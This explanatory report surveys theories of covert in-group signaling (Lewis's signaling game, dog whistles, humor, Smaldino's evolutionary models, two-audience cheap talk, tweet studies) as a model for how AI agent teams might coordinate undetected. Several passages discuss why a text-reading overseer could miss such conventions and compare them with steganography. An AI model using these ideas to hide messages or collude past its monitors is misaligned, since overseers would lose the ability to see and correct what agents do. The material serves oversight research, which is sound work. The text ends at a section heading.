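# Covert in-group signaling as a model for undetected coordination among AI agents

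## What is a covert signal, and why can one audience read it when another cannot?

A covert signal is one that its intended audience reads accurately and other listeners usually miss. For instance, when a politician includes a line from a hymn in a speech, churchgoers recognize the speaker as one of their own, while everyone else hears only a rhetorical flourish. An overt signal, such as a uniform or a candidate's plain statement of her religion, has a meaning that is clear to everyone who receives it. Anthropologists, linguists, philosophers and political scientists have all studied covert signals among people. This report uses the definition of a covert signal in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018), which models how such signals spread through a population.

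Developers now run AI models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, often in teams whose members write to one another. An overseer is the person or system that reads what the agents say or do and can intervene. If agents could signal covertly, an overseer might read every message and still not know what the team was doing.

An insider is a listener who has the knowledge needed to read a covert signal, and an outsider is one who lacks it. An insider need not be loyal to the group. A journalist who has covered a sect for twenty years and understands its phrases is an insider, even if she dislikes the sect.

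A signal also has to serve a purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates signals, which benefit the sender by changing what others do, from cues, which others can use without benefiting the sender. A wolf can learn from a deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, but the deer doesn't limp to inform the wolf. Likewise, an AI agent's prose style is a cue if it reveals which company built the agent. It becomes a signal only if the agent writes that way because of how some reader will respond.

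### Lewis's signaling game

The signaling game is the usual model of how an act with no meaning of its own comes to mean something. In it, a sender who knows something sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his book *Convention* (1969), and one of his examples was the lantern code of the American Revolution.

In April 1775 the rebels in Boston wanted to warn their allies which way the British troops would leave the city. Paul Revere later wrote, in an account that Boston 1775's *How the Signal Lanterns Started to Glow in American Culture* (2018) quotes, that he had settled a code with a Colonel Conant and some other men in Charlestown: two lanterns in the steeple of the North Church if the troops went by water, one if by land. On the night of April 18 two lanterns hung there for less than a minute, according to the American Battlefield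 Trust's *Old North Church*. (Philosophers tend to follow Longfellow's poem of 1860 and have Revere reading the lanterns. In fact he had arranged the signal, and lookouts in Charlestown read it.)

In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone model the situation as a game. The man in the steeple knows the route but can only hang lanterns. The receivers, who see only the lanterns, can prepare a defense. Each side follows a rule, and both earn 1 if the defense matches the route and 0 otherwise.

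| | Receivers take one as land, two as sea | Receivers take one as sea, two as land |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender hangs one for land, two for sea** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sender hangs one for sea, two for land** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two of the four combinations work, and they work equally well. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own rule. Nothing about lanterns favors one code over the other, so each side has to rely on what it expects the other to do. A convention, in this sense, is a shared way of using a signal that works because each party expects the others to follow it. Lewis's full definition adds that everyone prefers to conform as long as the others do, that some other pattern would also have worked, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia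 of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) goes through the definition clause by clause. Critics have attacked nearly every clause, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes the account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

The signaling part of the theory works without the common-knowledge clause, so it can apply to creatures or machines that don't reason about each other's reasoning. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, list four processes that can each maintain a pair of matching rules by keeping what succeeds and dropping what fails: natural selection, reinforcement learning, imitation of whoever is doing well, and rational choice. None of them guarantees signaling, because there is also an equilibrium in which the sender hangs one lantern every night whatever the troops do. The lantern then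 carries no information, and the receivers do best to fall back on some all-purpose defense.

People can find the useful equilibria without discussing them. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues took twelve students at a time, made six senders and six receivers, and paired them at random in every round. The sender saw one of two symbols and chose one of two signals. The receiver saw the signal and guessed the symbol, and both earned money if the guess was right. Small groups quickly settled on what the signals meant. They did so less reliably when there were three symbols, or when one of two symbols came up much more often, since a receiver could then be right most of the time by always guessing the common one.

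Lewis's game has no eavesdropper, but suppose a British officer in the street below the church sees the same lanterns as the lookouts. Even if he guesses that they are a code, he doesn't know which of the two equally good codes is in use, so he has even odds of guessing whether they mean land or sea. The arbitrariness that makes the code a convention also keeps him from reading it. If the rebels used the code every week, he would soon learn it by comparing the lanterns with what the militia did next. Lights in a steeple at night also look like a signal. Ordinary words are better cover because an outsider already has an explanation for why somebody said them.

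### One phrase, two listeners

With words, the insider's advantage is usually a matter of probability. Suppose a stranger uses a certain phrase in a speech, and two listeners want to know whether the stranger belongs to a certain group. Both begin by putting the chance at 10%. The insider knows that members of the group use the phrase in 30% of their speeches and other people in 3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her

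(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.030 / 0.057 ≈ 53%.

The outsider has never noticed that the phrase goes with the group. He thinks members and non-members use it equally often, say 3% of the time, and gets

(0.10 × 0.03) / (0.10 × 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 10%.

The outsider has heard every word that the insider heard but learned nothing about the speaker. Each listener's odds change by the ratio between the rates they assign to the two kinds of speaker. Her ratio is 10, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9. His ratio is 1, so his odds stay at 1:9, and they would stay there if he replaced 3% with any other figure, as long as he used it for both kinds of speaker. A cleaner recording or a closer reading of the transcript would not help him, because he doesn't know how other people talk and can't learn that from the speech.

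In this invented example, the insider ends at only 53%, so if she challenges the speaker, the speaker can truthfully answer that plenty of people use the phrase. If the speaker then uses a second, independent phrase that is equally strong evidence, the insider's odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92%, while the outsider stays at 10%. A series of individually harmless phrases can therefore make one listener nearly certain while another notices nothing. Someone who vaguely feels that members use the first phrase twice as often as other people falls in between, at 18% after hearing it.

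The listener's confidence also depends on how common members are. If one speaker in a hundred belongs to the group, a fully informed listener who hears the phrase once can be only 9% confident that the speaker is a member. Anyone who screens large numbers of speakers for rare members will therefore mostly flag nonmembers, even with perfect knowledge of the code.

### Henderson and McCready on dog whistles

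A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for the public and a further meaning for an in-group. The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready have developed the most detailed formal theory of dog whistles, based on the calculation above. In *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, McCready (2020) distinguishes two types. Identifying dog whistles signal the speaker's identity to insiders. When George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in his 2003 State of the Union address, most listeners heard a conventional religious phrase, but evangelicals heard one they connect with the worship of Jesus. The phrase probably added nothing to what Bush was saying about the American people, but it marked him as someone who talks as evangelicals do. Enriching dog whistles also change what insiders take the sentence to be about. When Representative Paul Ryan talked in 2014 about men not working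 "in our inner cities", everyone understood that he was referring to a place, but some listeners took him to mean African American neighborhoods in particular.

The theory handles both types through personas, the kinds of people speakers come across as. McCready's example is Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, who answered a question about vaccines by complaining of agencies tied to "big pharma". Speakers can favor or oppose vaccines and favor or oppose corporations, which gives four possible personas. The phrase rules out only the speaker who favors both. Listeners weigh the other three using Bayes' rule. The probability of a persona given the message is proportional to how likely the persona was beforehand, times how often people with that persona use such a message. Listeners can disagree about how often each persona's speakers use it, and the theory attributes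 the dog whistle to this disagreement.

Henderson and McCready (2020), in *Towards functional, agent-based models of dogwhistle communication*, turned this into a computer program with three kinds of listener: the in-group, a "savvy" part of the out-group that knows how the in-group talks, and a naive part that doesn't. All three start with a 40% probability that the speaker has the persona that opposes both vaccines and corporations. In-group and savvy listeners expect a speaker of that kind to say "Big Pharma" 80% of the time, and naive listeners expect it 15% of the time. After hearing the phrase, in-group and savvy listeners raise their estimate to 60%, while naive listeners raise theirs to only 42%. Henderson and McCready chose these inputs for illustration and measured none of them, so the result shows only that the mechanism works on paper. In the model, savvy listeners read the signal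 as well as the in-group does, even though they oppose the group.

Why would a speaker bother? In the theory, a listener's belief in a persona is worth something to the speaker, depending on how much the speaker likes that persona and how much the listener does. For each persona the speaker's payoff from one listener is

P(persona given message) × (1 + speaker's liking + listener's liking),

and the total is the sum over personas and listeners. McCready leaves the numerical example to the audience, but it is easy to supply one. Take only the risky persona. Say the speaker's liking for it is 1, an in-group listener's is 1, and an out-group listener's is −6. Belief is then worth 3 per unit from the in-group listener and −4 from the other. With one of each in the room, and a naive outsider, the phrase earns 0.60 × 3 − 0.42 × 4 = 0.12. Leaving both listeners at 40% would have earned −0.40, and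 an open declaration that convinced both of them completely would have earned −1. Replace the naive outsider with a savvy one and the phrase earns −0.60, worse than keeping quiet. Everything depends on who is listening and what they know.

Enriching dog whistles take one more step. The listener first works out the speaker's persona and then uses it to decide what the words refer to, much as "the game" means different things when a chess player or a football fan says it. A listener who misses the persona therefore misses the covert meaning. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) applies the same two steps to "cosmopolitan", which an in-group can take to mean Jewish.

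The case against rival theories bears on where an overseer should look. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that the hidden content is part of the expression's conventional meaning, as contempt is part of the meaning of a slur. McCready replies that nobody can know what a slur means without knowing that it insults people, whereas many people know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations. Conventional content is also hard to disown. Someone who uses a slur for Germans can't coherently add that he has nothing against them, but someone who remarks that a neighbor is on welfare can deny any hostility to social programs.

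Justin Khoo, another philosopher, takes the opposite view, that the listener simply adds her own background beliefs to what the speaker literally said. If she believes that people in the inner city are mostly Black, she infers for herself that the remark is about mostly Black people. But if this were right, any phrase with the same literal meaning as "inner city" should work just as well, and "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't.

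Jennifer Saul has tried treating dog whistles as ordinary conversational hints, the kind a listener works out when a remark seems beside the point. Her example is Bush's statement that he opposed the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Opponents of abortion compare that ruling with *Roe v. Wade*. McCready objects that the people who found the remark beside the point were those who didn't know the code, so on Saul's account they should have been the ones looking for a hint.

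 Savvy listeners had nothing to puzzle over, since that is how people in their circles talk about abortion.

Together, these objections imply that there must be a convention about the particular expression that isn't part of its meaning. Henderson and McCready propose that this convention links the expression to a kind of speaker. If so, an overseer's system that checks what messages mean would be checking the wrong thing. The theory also doesn't establish whether a speaker intended the signal. Stein said that she thought vaccines work, and listeners who took her for an opponent of vaccines may have made a reasonable inference and still been wrong.

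Some dog whistles are not covert signals. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* reports Saul's distinction between dog whistles that the in-group recognizes and those that bring certain attitudes to mind without the listener noticing. The second kind falls outside the definition because it influences people without anyone reading it.

### Jokes that need a key

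Smaldino and colleagues suggest that humor may be a much more common form of covert signaling than the notorious examples from politics. They draw on the encryption theory of humor, which *Signals of humor* credits to Flamson and Barrett in 2008. According to this theory, a deliberate joke has at least two readings, one of which depends on information that the speaker leaves unsaid. That information works as a key that lets some listeners get the joke, while those without it hear a flat or slightly strange remark.

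The speaker shows that she has the key by making the joke, without stating what the key is. Smaldino and colleagues compare this to a digital signature. The listener shows that he has it too when he laughs, so both can know that they share something, while a third person at the table knows only that two people laughed. A dog whistle in a televised speech doesn't create this mutual knowledge because the speaker gets no such reply.

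*Prosody in spontaneous humor* (2011) looked for evidence by comparing joking remarks with ordinary ones by the same speakers at the monthly business meetings of a collective farm in northeastern Brazil. The researchers identified jokes by listening for laughter, so the sample excludes jokes that fell flat, which would best show what happens when a listener lacks the knowledge needed to get the joke. Laughter is also an imperfect sign that a listener understood, since Gibbs, Bryant and Colston note that people laugh for reasons other than humor. Smaldino and colleagues themselves acknowledge that not all humor takes this form.

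### Encryption, steganography and coordination without messages

The word "encryption" is a metaphor in that theory. Actual encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without a key, and the text usually isn't disguised as an innocent message. If Revere had sent a letter in cipher across the river, a British patrol that stopped the messenger would have known that the rebels had a secret, though not what it was. With a covert signal, the outsider gets a sentence he can read and has no reason to think he has missed anything.

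Steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one, comes closer. Revere might have written a letter about the price of flour and added the troops' route between the lines in invisible ink. The visible letter would have served only to hide the ink, which could have carried any message. In a dog whistle, the visible words are themselves the signal. They usually convey something limited, such as "I am one of you", and strangers can read them without having arranged anything beforehand. The border is not sharp. If two people agree in advance that a remark about flour means "by sea", one could reasonably call the remark either a covert signal or a very small piece of steganography.

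People can also coordinate without any message. Lewis's example in *Convention* is a few firms that want to keep their prices uniform. An explicit agreement would be an illegal conspiracy, so they fall into the habit of following one firm whenever it changes its price. An investigator who read all their letters would find no agreement. Sometimes people don't even need a habit. Lepore and Stone recount how the economist Thomas Schelling showed that strangers often pick the same option because it stands out. So when an overseer finds two agents acting in concert, that alone doesn't show that they are signaling.

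This kind of signaling requires a sender's rule, a receiver's rule that fits it, and some process that preserves the fit, none of which requires a human mind. Planer and Godfrey-Smith count reinforcement learning among such processes, and developers also use it to train AI models. An overseer that judges messages by their text alone may be in the same position as the listener who stayed at 10%, able to see every word but not knowing which agents use which words, or when. Could AI agents come to share conventions that such an overseer reads as ordinary text?

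## When does covert signaling pay better than open signaling?

A covert signal misses some of the intended audience that a plain statement would have reached. In the worked example based on Henderson and McCready's theory, the phrase was worth using only because the outsider was naive, and the example had just two listeners, with invented preferences. Smaldino and colleagues model a whole population in which people signal, form opinions of one another and then work together. Strategies that bring higher payoffs become more common.

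The difficulty in this population is that people want different things, not that anyone cheats. In the paper's example, a couple is planning a Saturday, and Chris wants to go to the opera while Pat wants to go to a monster truck rally. Each would rather go with the other than alone, but both might do better with partners who shared their tastes. So people have two aims that can conflict: finding others like themselves, and staying on decent terms with everyone else, whose help they may need later.

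### Who notices, and what they think of the speaker

Let s be the probability that two random members of the population are similar, meaning they have enough in common to work together well. This probability depends partly on how choosy people are, since a stricter standard for similarity makes s smaller.

In the model, everyone signals, either overtly or covertly. A signal's reception probability is the chance that a listener perceives what it conveys. For an overt signal, this is R for every listener, and listeners who perceive the signal learn whether they are similar to the speaker. For a covert signal, it is r for similar listeners, which is smaller than R. Dissimilar listeners never notice a covert signal and behave as if the speaker had sent none, so only similar people can be insiders.

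Each listener then likes the speaker, dislikes her or stays neutral. The model needs at least three attitudes because with only two, listeners would have to like or dislike everyone they knew nothing about, and a covert signaler would gain nothing by leaving them uninformed.

Listeners like a speaker they perceive as similar and dislike one they perceive as dissimilar. When they can't tell whether a speaker is similar, *generous* listeners stay neutral and *churlish* listeners dislike her. The share of churlish behavior in the population, α, runs from 0 (everyone is generous) to 1 (everyone is churlish).

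As an invented example, suppose a speaker faces 1,000 people, with s = 0.1, R = 0.8 and r = 0.2. Then 100 of them are similar to her and 900 are not.

| | Overt signal | Covert signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar listeners who notice, and like her** | 80 | 20 |
| **Dissimilar listeners who notice, and dislike her** | 720 | 0 |
| **Listeners who notice nothing** | 200 | 980 |

The overt signal makes her four times as many friends as the covert one, but it also makes 720 people dislike her. Whether it leaves her better off depends on whether she can choose whom she works with.

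### When people can't choose their partners

Under forced choice, people work with whomever they happen to get, as when a teacher pairs two students for a project with a joint grade. Both partners start from a payoff of 1, whether or not they are similar. If one dislikes the other, he makes the work harder, and the disliked partner loses d. If they dislike each other, each loses a further δ.

Suppose all 1,000 listeners are generous. If the speaker signals overtly, her partner will dislike her with probability 0.72. With d = 0.1, she loses 0.072 on average, plus a little more because the dislike is sometimes mutual. If she signals covertly, nobody dislikes her and she loses nothing.

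If listeners are churlish, the result reverses and overt signaling does slightly better. The 200 people who missed her overt signal now dislike her too, for a total of 920, compared with 980 if she signals covertly. The extra 60 are similar to her and would have liked her if she had signaled overtly.

Somewhere between these extremes the two signals do equally well. To find that point, compare the chances that a random partner dislikes her:

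- After an overt signal, the partner either noticed that they are dissimilar, with probability R(1 − s), or missed the signal and dislikes her by default, with probability α(1 − R).
- After a covert signal, the partner likes her if he is similar and noticed, which has probability rs. Otherwise he dislikes her with probability α, for a total of α(1 − rs).

The covert signal is better when

α(1 − rs) < R(1 − s) + α(1 − R).

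Moving the α terms to the left gives α(R − rs) < R(1 − s), and dividing both sides by R − rs gives the threshold

α < α̂ = (1 − s) / (1 − (r/R)s).

With s = 0.1 and r/R = 0.25, as in the table, α̂ = 0.9 / 0.975 ≈ 0.92. Covert signals therefore do better under forced choice unless more than about 92% of the population's default behavior is churlish. The threshold doesn't depend on the costs d and δ because they determine how much dislike hurts, and the comparison depends only on which signal attracts more dislike.

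The threshold barely depends on whether insiders understand the covert signal. If none of them did (r = 0), α̂ would still be 1 − s, or 0.9. Under forced choice, nearly all the benefit of a covert signal comes from keeping information from the other 900 people, and the speaker could get most of that benefit by saying nothing.

Under forced choice, receivers have no reason to be ungenerous. Partners are assigned regardless, so disliking a stranger doesn't get anyone a better partner, and it risks the extra loss δ if the stranger dislikes them back. As long as δ is above zero, α falls. Once α is below α̂, covert signals spread, even in a population that started out entirely churlish.

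### When people can choose

Under free choice, similar partners earn 1 each and dissimilar partners earn nothing. Attitudes no longer affect how well a pair works together, only which pairs form. If one person likes another, that multiplies the odds of their pairing up by w_L, which is above 1, while dislike multiplies the odds by w_D, which is below 1. Both people's attitudes count, so mutual liking multiplies the odds by w_L squared. Smaldino and colleagues treat these factors as fixed features of the social environment, which keeps any strategy from sorting people perfectly.

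This example uses the generous population again, with w_L = 1.1 and w_D = 0.9, and ignores the speaker's own opinion of her listeners. After an overt signal, the 100 similar people have a total weight of 80 × 1.1 + 20 = 108, and the 900 dissimilar people have a total weight of 720 × 0.9 + 180 = 828. Her chance of a similar partner is therefore 108/936, or 11.5%. After a covert signal, it is 102/1,002, or 10.2%, only slightly above the 10% chance from a random draw.

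Here, dislike between dissimilar people helps her because it keeps away partners she would have gained nothing from. A receiver also benefits from churlishness, because avoiding people he knows nothing about leaves more room for those he knows to be similar.

Smaldino and colleagues show that free choice favors overt signals and churlish receivers at every setting the model permits. This pressure scales with s(1 − s), so it weakens when almost everybody or almost nobody is similar, because there is then little to sort.

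### Three outcomes

Real life mixes the two settings. The model gives free choice a weight q and forced choice a weight 1 − q, so a person's expected payoff is

Ω + q × P(partner is similar) + (1 − q) × [1 − P(partner dislikes her) × (d + P(she dislikes partner) × δ)],

where Ω stands for whatever she earns elsewhere. With equal weights, the overt signaler in the example gains about 0.007 from better sorting and loses 0.036 or slightly more to dislike. She should signal covertly.

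But receivers adapt too, which can change which kind of signaling does better. Smaldino and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with three sets of parameter values, all with q = 0.5, d = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Outcome | s | r/R | w_L | w_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covert signals take over** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| **Overt signals take over** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| **Both persist** | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

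With the first set, covert signaling is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone does it, a few overt signalers can't get higher payoffs and spread. Some churlishness often survives. The equations suggest that this is because hardly anybody dislikes anybody when everyone signals covertly and almost everyone is generous, so a slightly churlish receiver rarely meets the mutual dislike that would lower his payoff.

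The second set differs only in w_D. Dislike now cuts the odds of a pairing by 40% instead of 10%, so people can avoid each other much more effectively. Overt signals are still no better among generous receivers. In the 1,000-person example, the overt signaler's chance of a similar partner rises to 15%, which is worth 0.024 more than the covert signaler's chance, but dislike still lowers her payoff by 0.036. More effective avoidance also benefits churlish receivers, however, so α rises. Once everyone is churlish, the covert signaler attracts more dislike than the overt one (980 people against 920) and finds fewer similar partners (11.5% against 15.6%).

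With the third set, the population settles on a mixture of covert and overt signals. The conditions that favor covert signals also make receivers more churlish, which helps overt signals. Overt signals in turn make receivers more generous, which helps covert ones.

One result sounds backwards. In the full model, covert signals do better when r/R is low, that is, when insiders often miss them. Under forced choice alone the opposite holds, since a higher r/R raises the threshold α̂. The difference lies in what a receiver can infer from noticing nothing. In a population of covert signalers, the chance that someone is similar, given that the receiver noticed no signal from her, is

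s(1 − r) / (1 − rs).

With s = 0.1 and r = 0.2, a receiver who notices no signal should put the chance that the other person is similar to him at 8.2%, not far below the 10% he would have assumed anyway. With r = 0.9, the chance is 1.1%. If insiders almost always catch the signal, anyone who seems not to have sent one is almost certainly dissimilar, and receivers who can choose partners do well to avoid her. If insiders sometimes miss the signal, a receiver can still think that she may be similar and that he missed hers.

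### Why a higher cost of dislike isn't enough

In the model, covert signaling requires some penalty for being disliked, but raising that penalty soon stops making much difference. Smaldino and colleagues computed the largest weight on free choice at which covert signaling remains stable, for various values of the penalty (d) and of how common similarity is (s). When similarity is common, even a very large d doesn't make covert signaling stable.

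The penalty d falls on the person who is disliked, not on the receivers who dislike them, so raising d gives receivers no reason to be more generous and doesn't change where α settles. A higher s lowers the threshold α̂ that α has to stay under, because when more people are similar, a covert signaler leaves more potential friends uninformed. With r/R = 0.5, the ratio used in this computation, α̂ is 0.95 at s = 0.1, 0.67 at s = 0.5 and 0.18 at s = 0.9. Once α is above α̂, covert signals attract more dislike than overt ones, and a higher d increases their disadvantage.

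Raising δ would have a different effect, because the person who dislikes shares that loss. If δ is too large, receivers stop disliking even people they know to be dissimilar, so nobody needs to hide anything. The analysis covers only values of δ small enough to avoid this.

Smaldino and colleagues use these results to explain why openly worn ethnic markers and covert signals can exist in the same society. Between groups, people may gain so little from cooperating with strangers that alienating them does little harm, and an overt marker is an efficient way to find members of one's own group. Within a group, everyone already shares a language and basic norms, so finding an even better match adds only a little, while a quarrel with a colleague or neighbor can do a lot of harm. They also suggest that large, diverse societies should produce more covert signaling, though they report from their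 fieldwork that it occurs fairly regularly in small ones too.

They then extend the argument to political psychology, where some studies have found that Western conservatives tend to see ambiguous people as hostile and liberals tend to see them as neutral. This evidence fits the model more loosely, because the studies weren't designed to test it and plenty of other theories could explain the difference.

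### What if outsiders notice?

The most important assumption is that dissimilar listeners never notice a covert signal. This rules out the savvy outsider of the previous section, who knows the code and dislikes the people who use it. The assumption is also false for at least some real signals. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) estimated from an experiment with political tweets that outsiders perceived covert signals about half the time.

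Smaldino and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't change qualitatively if outsiders sometimes notice covert signals. The arithmetic supports this for the choice between covert and overt signals. If a tenth of the 900 outsiders in the example could read the covert signal, the forced-choice threshold would fall only from 0.92 to 0.91. But they add that a "quiet" strategy of not signaling at all might then invade, which seems a bigger problem than their brief mention implies.

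In the generous population from earlier, with w_L = 1.1 and w_D = 0.9, sending a covert signal instead of staying silent raises the chance of a similar partner from 10% to 10.2%. Under forced choice, neither the signaler nor the silent person loses anything if no outsider notices the signal. If 20 of the 900 outsiders notice it and dislike the signaler, her expected loss under forced choice cancels her gain under free choice. Silence is better if more than 20 do, so in this example a covert signal must go unnoticed by about 98% of outsiders to be worth sending.

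That figure depends heavily on how much liking raises the odds of a pairing. If liking doubled the odds instead of raising them by a tenth, the covert signal would remain worthwhile until about 22% of outsiders noticed it. Sorting that strong also helps overt signals, so they would compete more with covert ones. In general, people should signal covertly when they have a fair amount to gain from finding each other, and otherwise stay silent.

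*Dynamics of covert signaling* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2024) presents a model in which members of both groups learn what signals mean, and outsiders have a reason to find out who belongs to which group. The model produces one of three patterns, depending on how likely detection is and how much harm it does. In saturation, every identity signal becomes a stable convention. In cycling, outsiders learn a signal and insiders replace it with a new one. In suppression, informative signals never emerge. A covert signal can stay covert forever in the 2018 model, but that looks like a special case once outsiders can learn.

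The 2018 model also assumes that receivers don't act strategically to improve a collaboration or get out of a bad one, that nobody can fake similarity, and that everyone has the same chance of meeting someone similar. The last assumption is clearly false of most societies. The parameter values are illustrative, not measured, so the table of outcomes shows that each pattern is possible but not how common it is.

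### Minorities that nobody can see

In *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, Smaldino and Turner (2021) propose an "instrumental" theory of identity signals, based on what the signals do for the people who use them. They formalize it with an agent-based model, which simulates individuals instead of solving equations for a population's averages. They expect members of "invisible" minorities to signal covertly more often than other people do, because these people meet others like themselves less often.

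The threshold from the 2018 model gives a feel for why minority status matters. Imagine a population in which 10% of people hold one view and 90% hold another, with r/R = 0.25. For a member of the minority s is 0.1, so covert signals do better under forced choice as long as α is below 0.92. For a member of the majority s is 0.9, and the threshold is only 0.13. If half of the population's default behavior is churlish, then in the same town, facing the same listeners, the minority member does best to hint and the majority member does best to speak openly. (This borrows a formula that assumes a uniform population, so it is a rough guide and not Smaldino and Turner's own result.)

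Covert signaling is more useful when group membership is invisible, because people whose membership is visible can find each other without a signal and have less to hide. Someone with an unpopular political opinion has to signal it to find others who share it, but may want to hide it from everyone else.

The other conditions in the instrumental theory are close to those in the 2018 model. Covert signaling is favored when people are generous toward strangers, when being discovered as dissimilar is harmful, and when people have limited freedom to associate only with those they prefer. The main change is that Smaldino and Turner predict not only which populations will signal covertly, as the 2018 model does, but also who within a population will do so. According to van der Does and colleagues, both models set the probability that outsiders receive a covert signal at zero.

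### Two audiences that understand the same words

A much earlier economics paper, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), considers a speaker who knows something that his two listeners don't. His claims are cheap talk, meaning that he gives up nothing by making them, they don't commit him to anything, and the listeners can't check them. He uses no code, so both listeners understand him, but they may have reason not to believe him because he might gain by misleading one of them.

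In the model, the world is in one of two states, and two listeners, Ann and Beth, each want to match their action to the true state. Let v₁ be how much better off the speaker is in state 1 if Ann's action matches the state than if it doesn't, and let v₂ be the same for state 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding values for Beth. A negative value means that the speaker would rather the listener chose the wrong action in that state.

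Ann can believe what the speaker tells her in private only if he has no reason to lie to her in either state, so v₁ and v₂ must both be at least zero. The same goes for Beth with w₁ and w₂. In public he has to tell both women the same thing, so he compares the total effect of the truth with that of the lie. Honest public talk therefore requires that v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ both be at least zero.

Five cases follow. The numbers below are invented to show one example of each.

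| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Believable to Ann in private? | Believable to Beth in private? | Believable in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full communication** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **One-sided discipline** | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Mutual discipline** | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | No | No | Yes |
| **Subversion** | 2, 2 | 1, −3 | Yes | No | No |
| **No communication** | 1, −2 | 1, −1 | No | No | No |

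Letters of recommendation are one of Farrell and Gibbons's examples of subversion. A professor may be frank with an employer about a weak student, but less so if he knows the student will read the letter. Their example of mutual discipline is a politician facing liberals and conservatives. He would tell either group in private that he is on its side, so neither has reason to believe him. If he speaks to both at once, a lie that wins over one group loses the other, so he may tell the truth.

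A covert signal lets the speaker talk in public and have only one audience understand, an option this model lacks. In the subversion case, that restores honest communication. The professor can write that the student "was always punctual", trusting the employer to notice what he left out and the student to feel pleased. In the mutual discipline case, it may do harm, because an outsider who listens in disciplines a speaker only to the extent that she understands him. If the politician can reassure each half of the room in words that the other half misses, he is back to making private promises, and neither half's presence keeps him honest with the other.

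Farrell and Gibbons also raise the question of why insiders should believe a covert signal, which Smaldino and colleagues leave out. In the 2018 model, a covert signal always reveals true similarity. But under forced choice, everyone wants to seem similar to everyone else to avoid being disliked. If impostors can learn the words and lose nothing by using them, they will use them too, and insiders should then discount them. A covert signal stays informative only if impostors don't know it or have nothing to gain by using it.

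Some speakers do best by saying nothing, even when both audiences would believe them. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If the chances look even and each employee cares more about not missing a promotion than about wasting time at the firm, both will stay while they are unsure. An honest announcement would drive away the employee who won't be promoted, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing. Covertly telling the winner wouldn't help the boss either, because that employee would stay anyway.

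The division into five cases holds only when there are two possible states. With two states, if honesty works with each listener in private, it always works in public, because sums of non-negative numbers can't be negative. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the speaker three possible types and found cases in which the speaker can convey information to the listeners in private but can't make a credible public statement. So a speaker with richer information to convey can have more reason to want a channel that only one audience understands.

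## Do people signal covertly as the theory predicts?

Experiments can test two predictions from the models of covert signaling. People should signal covertly more often when more of their audience is dissimilar to them, and when being disliked harms them more. Covert signals are hard to find because a researcher who doesn't share the group's knowledge will miss them. Van der Does and colleagues therefore showed the same tweets to people with different politics and looked for tweets that some understood and others didn't.

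They were measuring an insider-outsider gap, the difference between how insiders and comparable outsiders respond to the same message. (*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) applies a similar comparison to AI agents.) As an example, they point to tweets containing the words "remember that scene" from November 9, 2016, the day after Donald Trump's election. To understand such a tweet, a reader had to know the film and realize that the writer was talking about the election.

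### Finding the covert tweets

The tweets came from the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers began with followers of eight far-left and far-right news accounts on Twitter and kept the 20% on each side who followed the most partisan news. The theory implies that people with mixed audiences should be the most covert, but hardly any of these accounts had followers from the other side. The researchers settled for a weaker kind of mixed audience. They compared strongly partisan accounts whose followers paid little attention to partisan news with accounts whose followers were about as partisan as they were. They sampled 5,215 tweets after excluding replies, retweets, very short tweets and tweets with images or news links.

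Next, 1,992 raters from the far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right judged 50 tweets each. They guessed the author's politics on a seven-point scale, or answered "not political", and reported how negatively they felt about the tweet and how offensive people like themselves would find it. A tweet counted as potentially covert if far partisans saw its political content while moderates on the same side placed it near the center and didn't mind it. A tweet counted as overt if everyone saw that it was political and agreed on which side it favored, but left and right disagreed about whether they liked it. These criteria left 164 candidates, from which the four researchers chose 20 covert and 20 overt tweets for each side.

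Outside the laboratory, the ratings also gave some support to the first prediction. Political tweets were more often covert when the author's followers were less partisan than the author. People with such followings may differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

I see two weaknesses in the selection.

Some tweets had only three raters from each group, and a statistical model of the ratings left half of their variation unexplained. With several thousand averages this noisy, some of the tweets picked for having the most extreme ones will look covert by chance. The researchers also assumed that extreme partisans can understand the other side's codes, since people preoccupied with an opponent learn how that opponent talks. An "insider" for a left-wing tweet may therefore be a far-right reader who understands it but is deeply hostile to it.

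### A payoff model in which opponents notice

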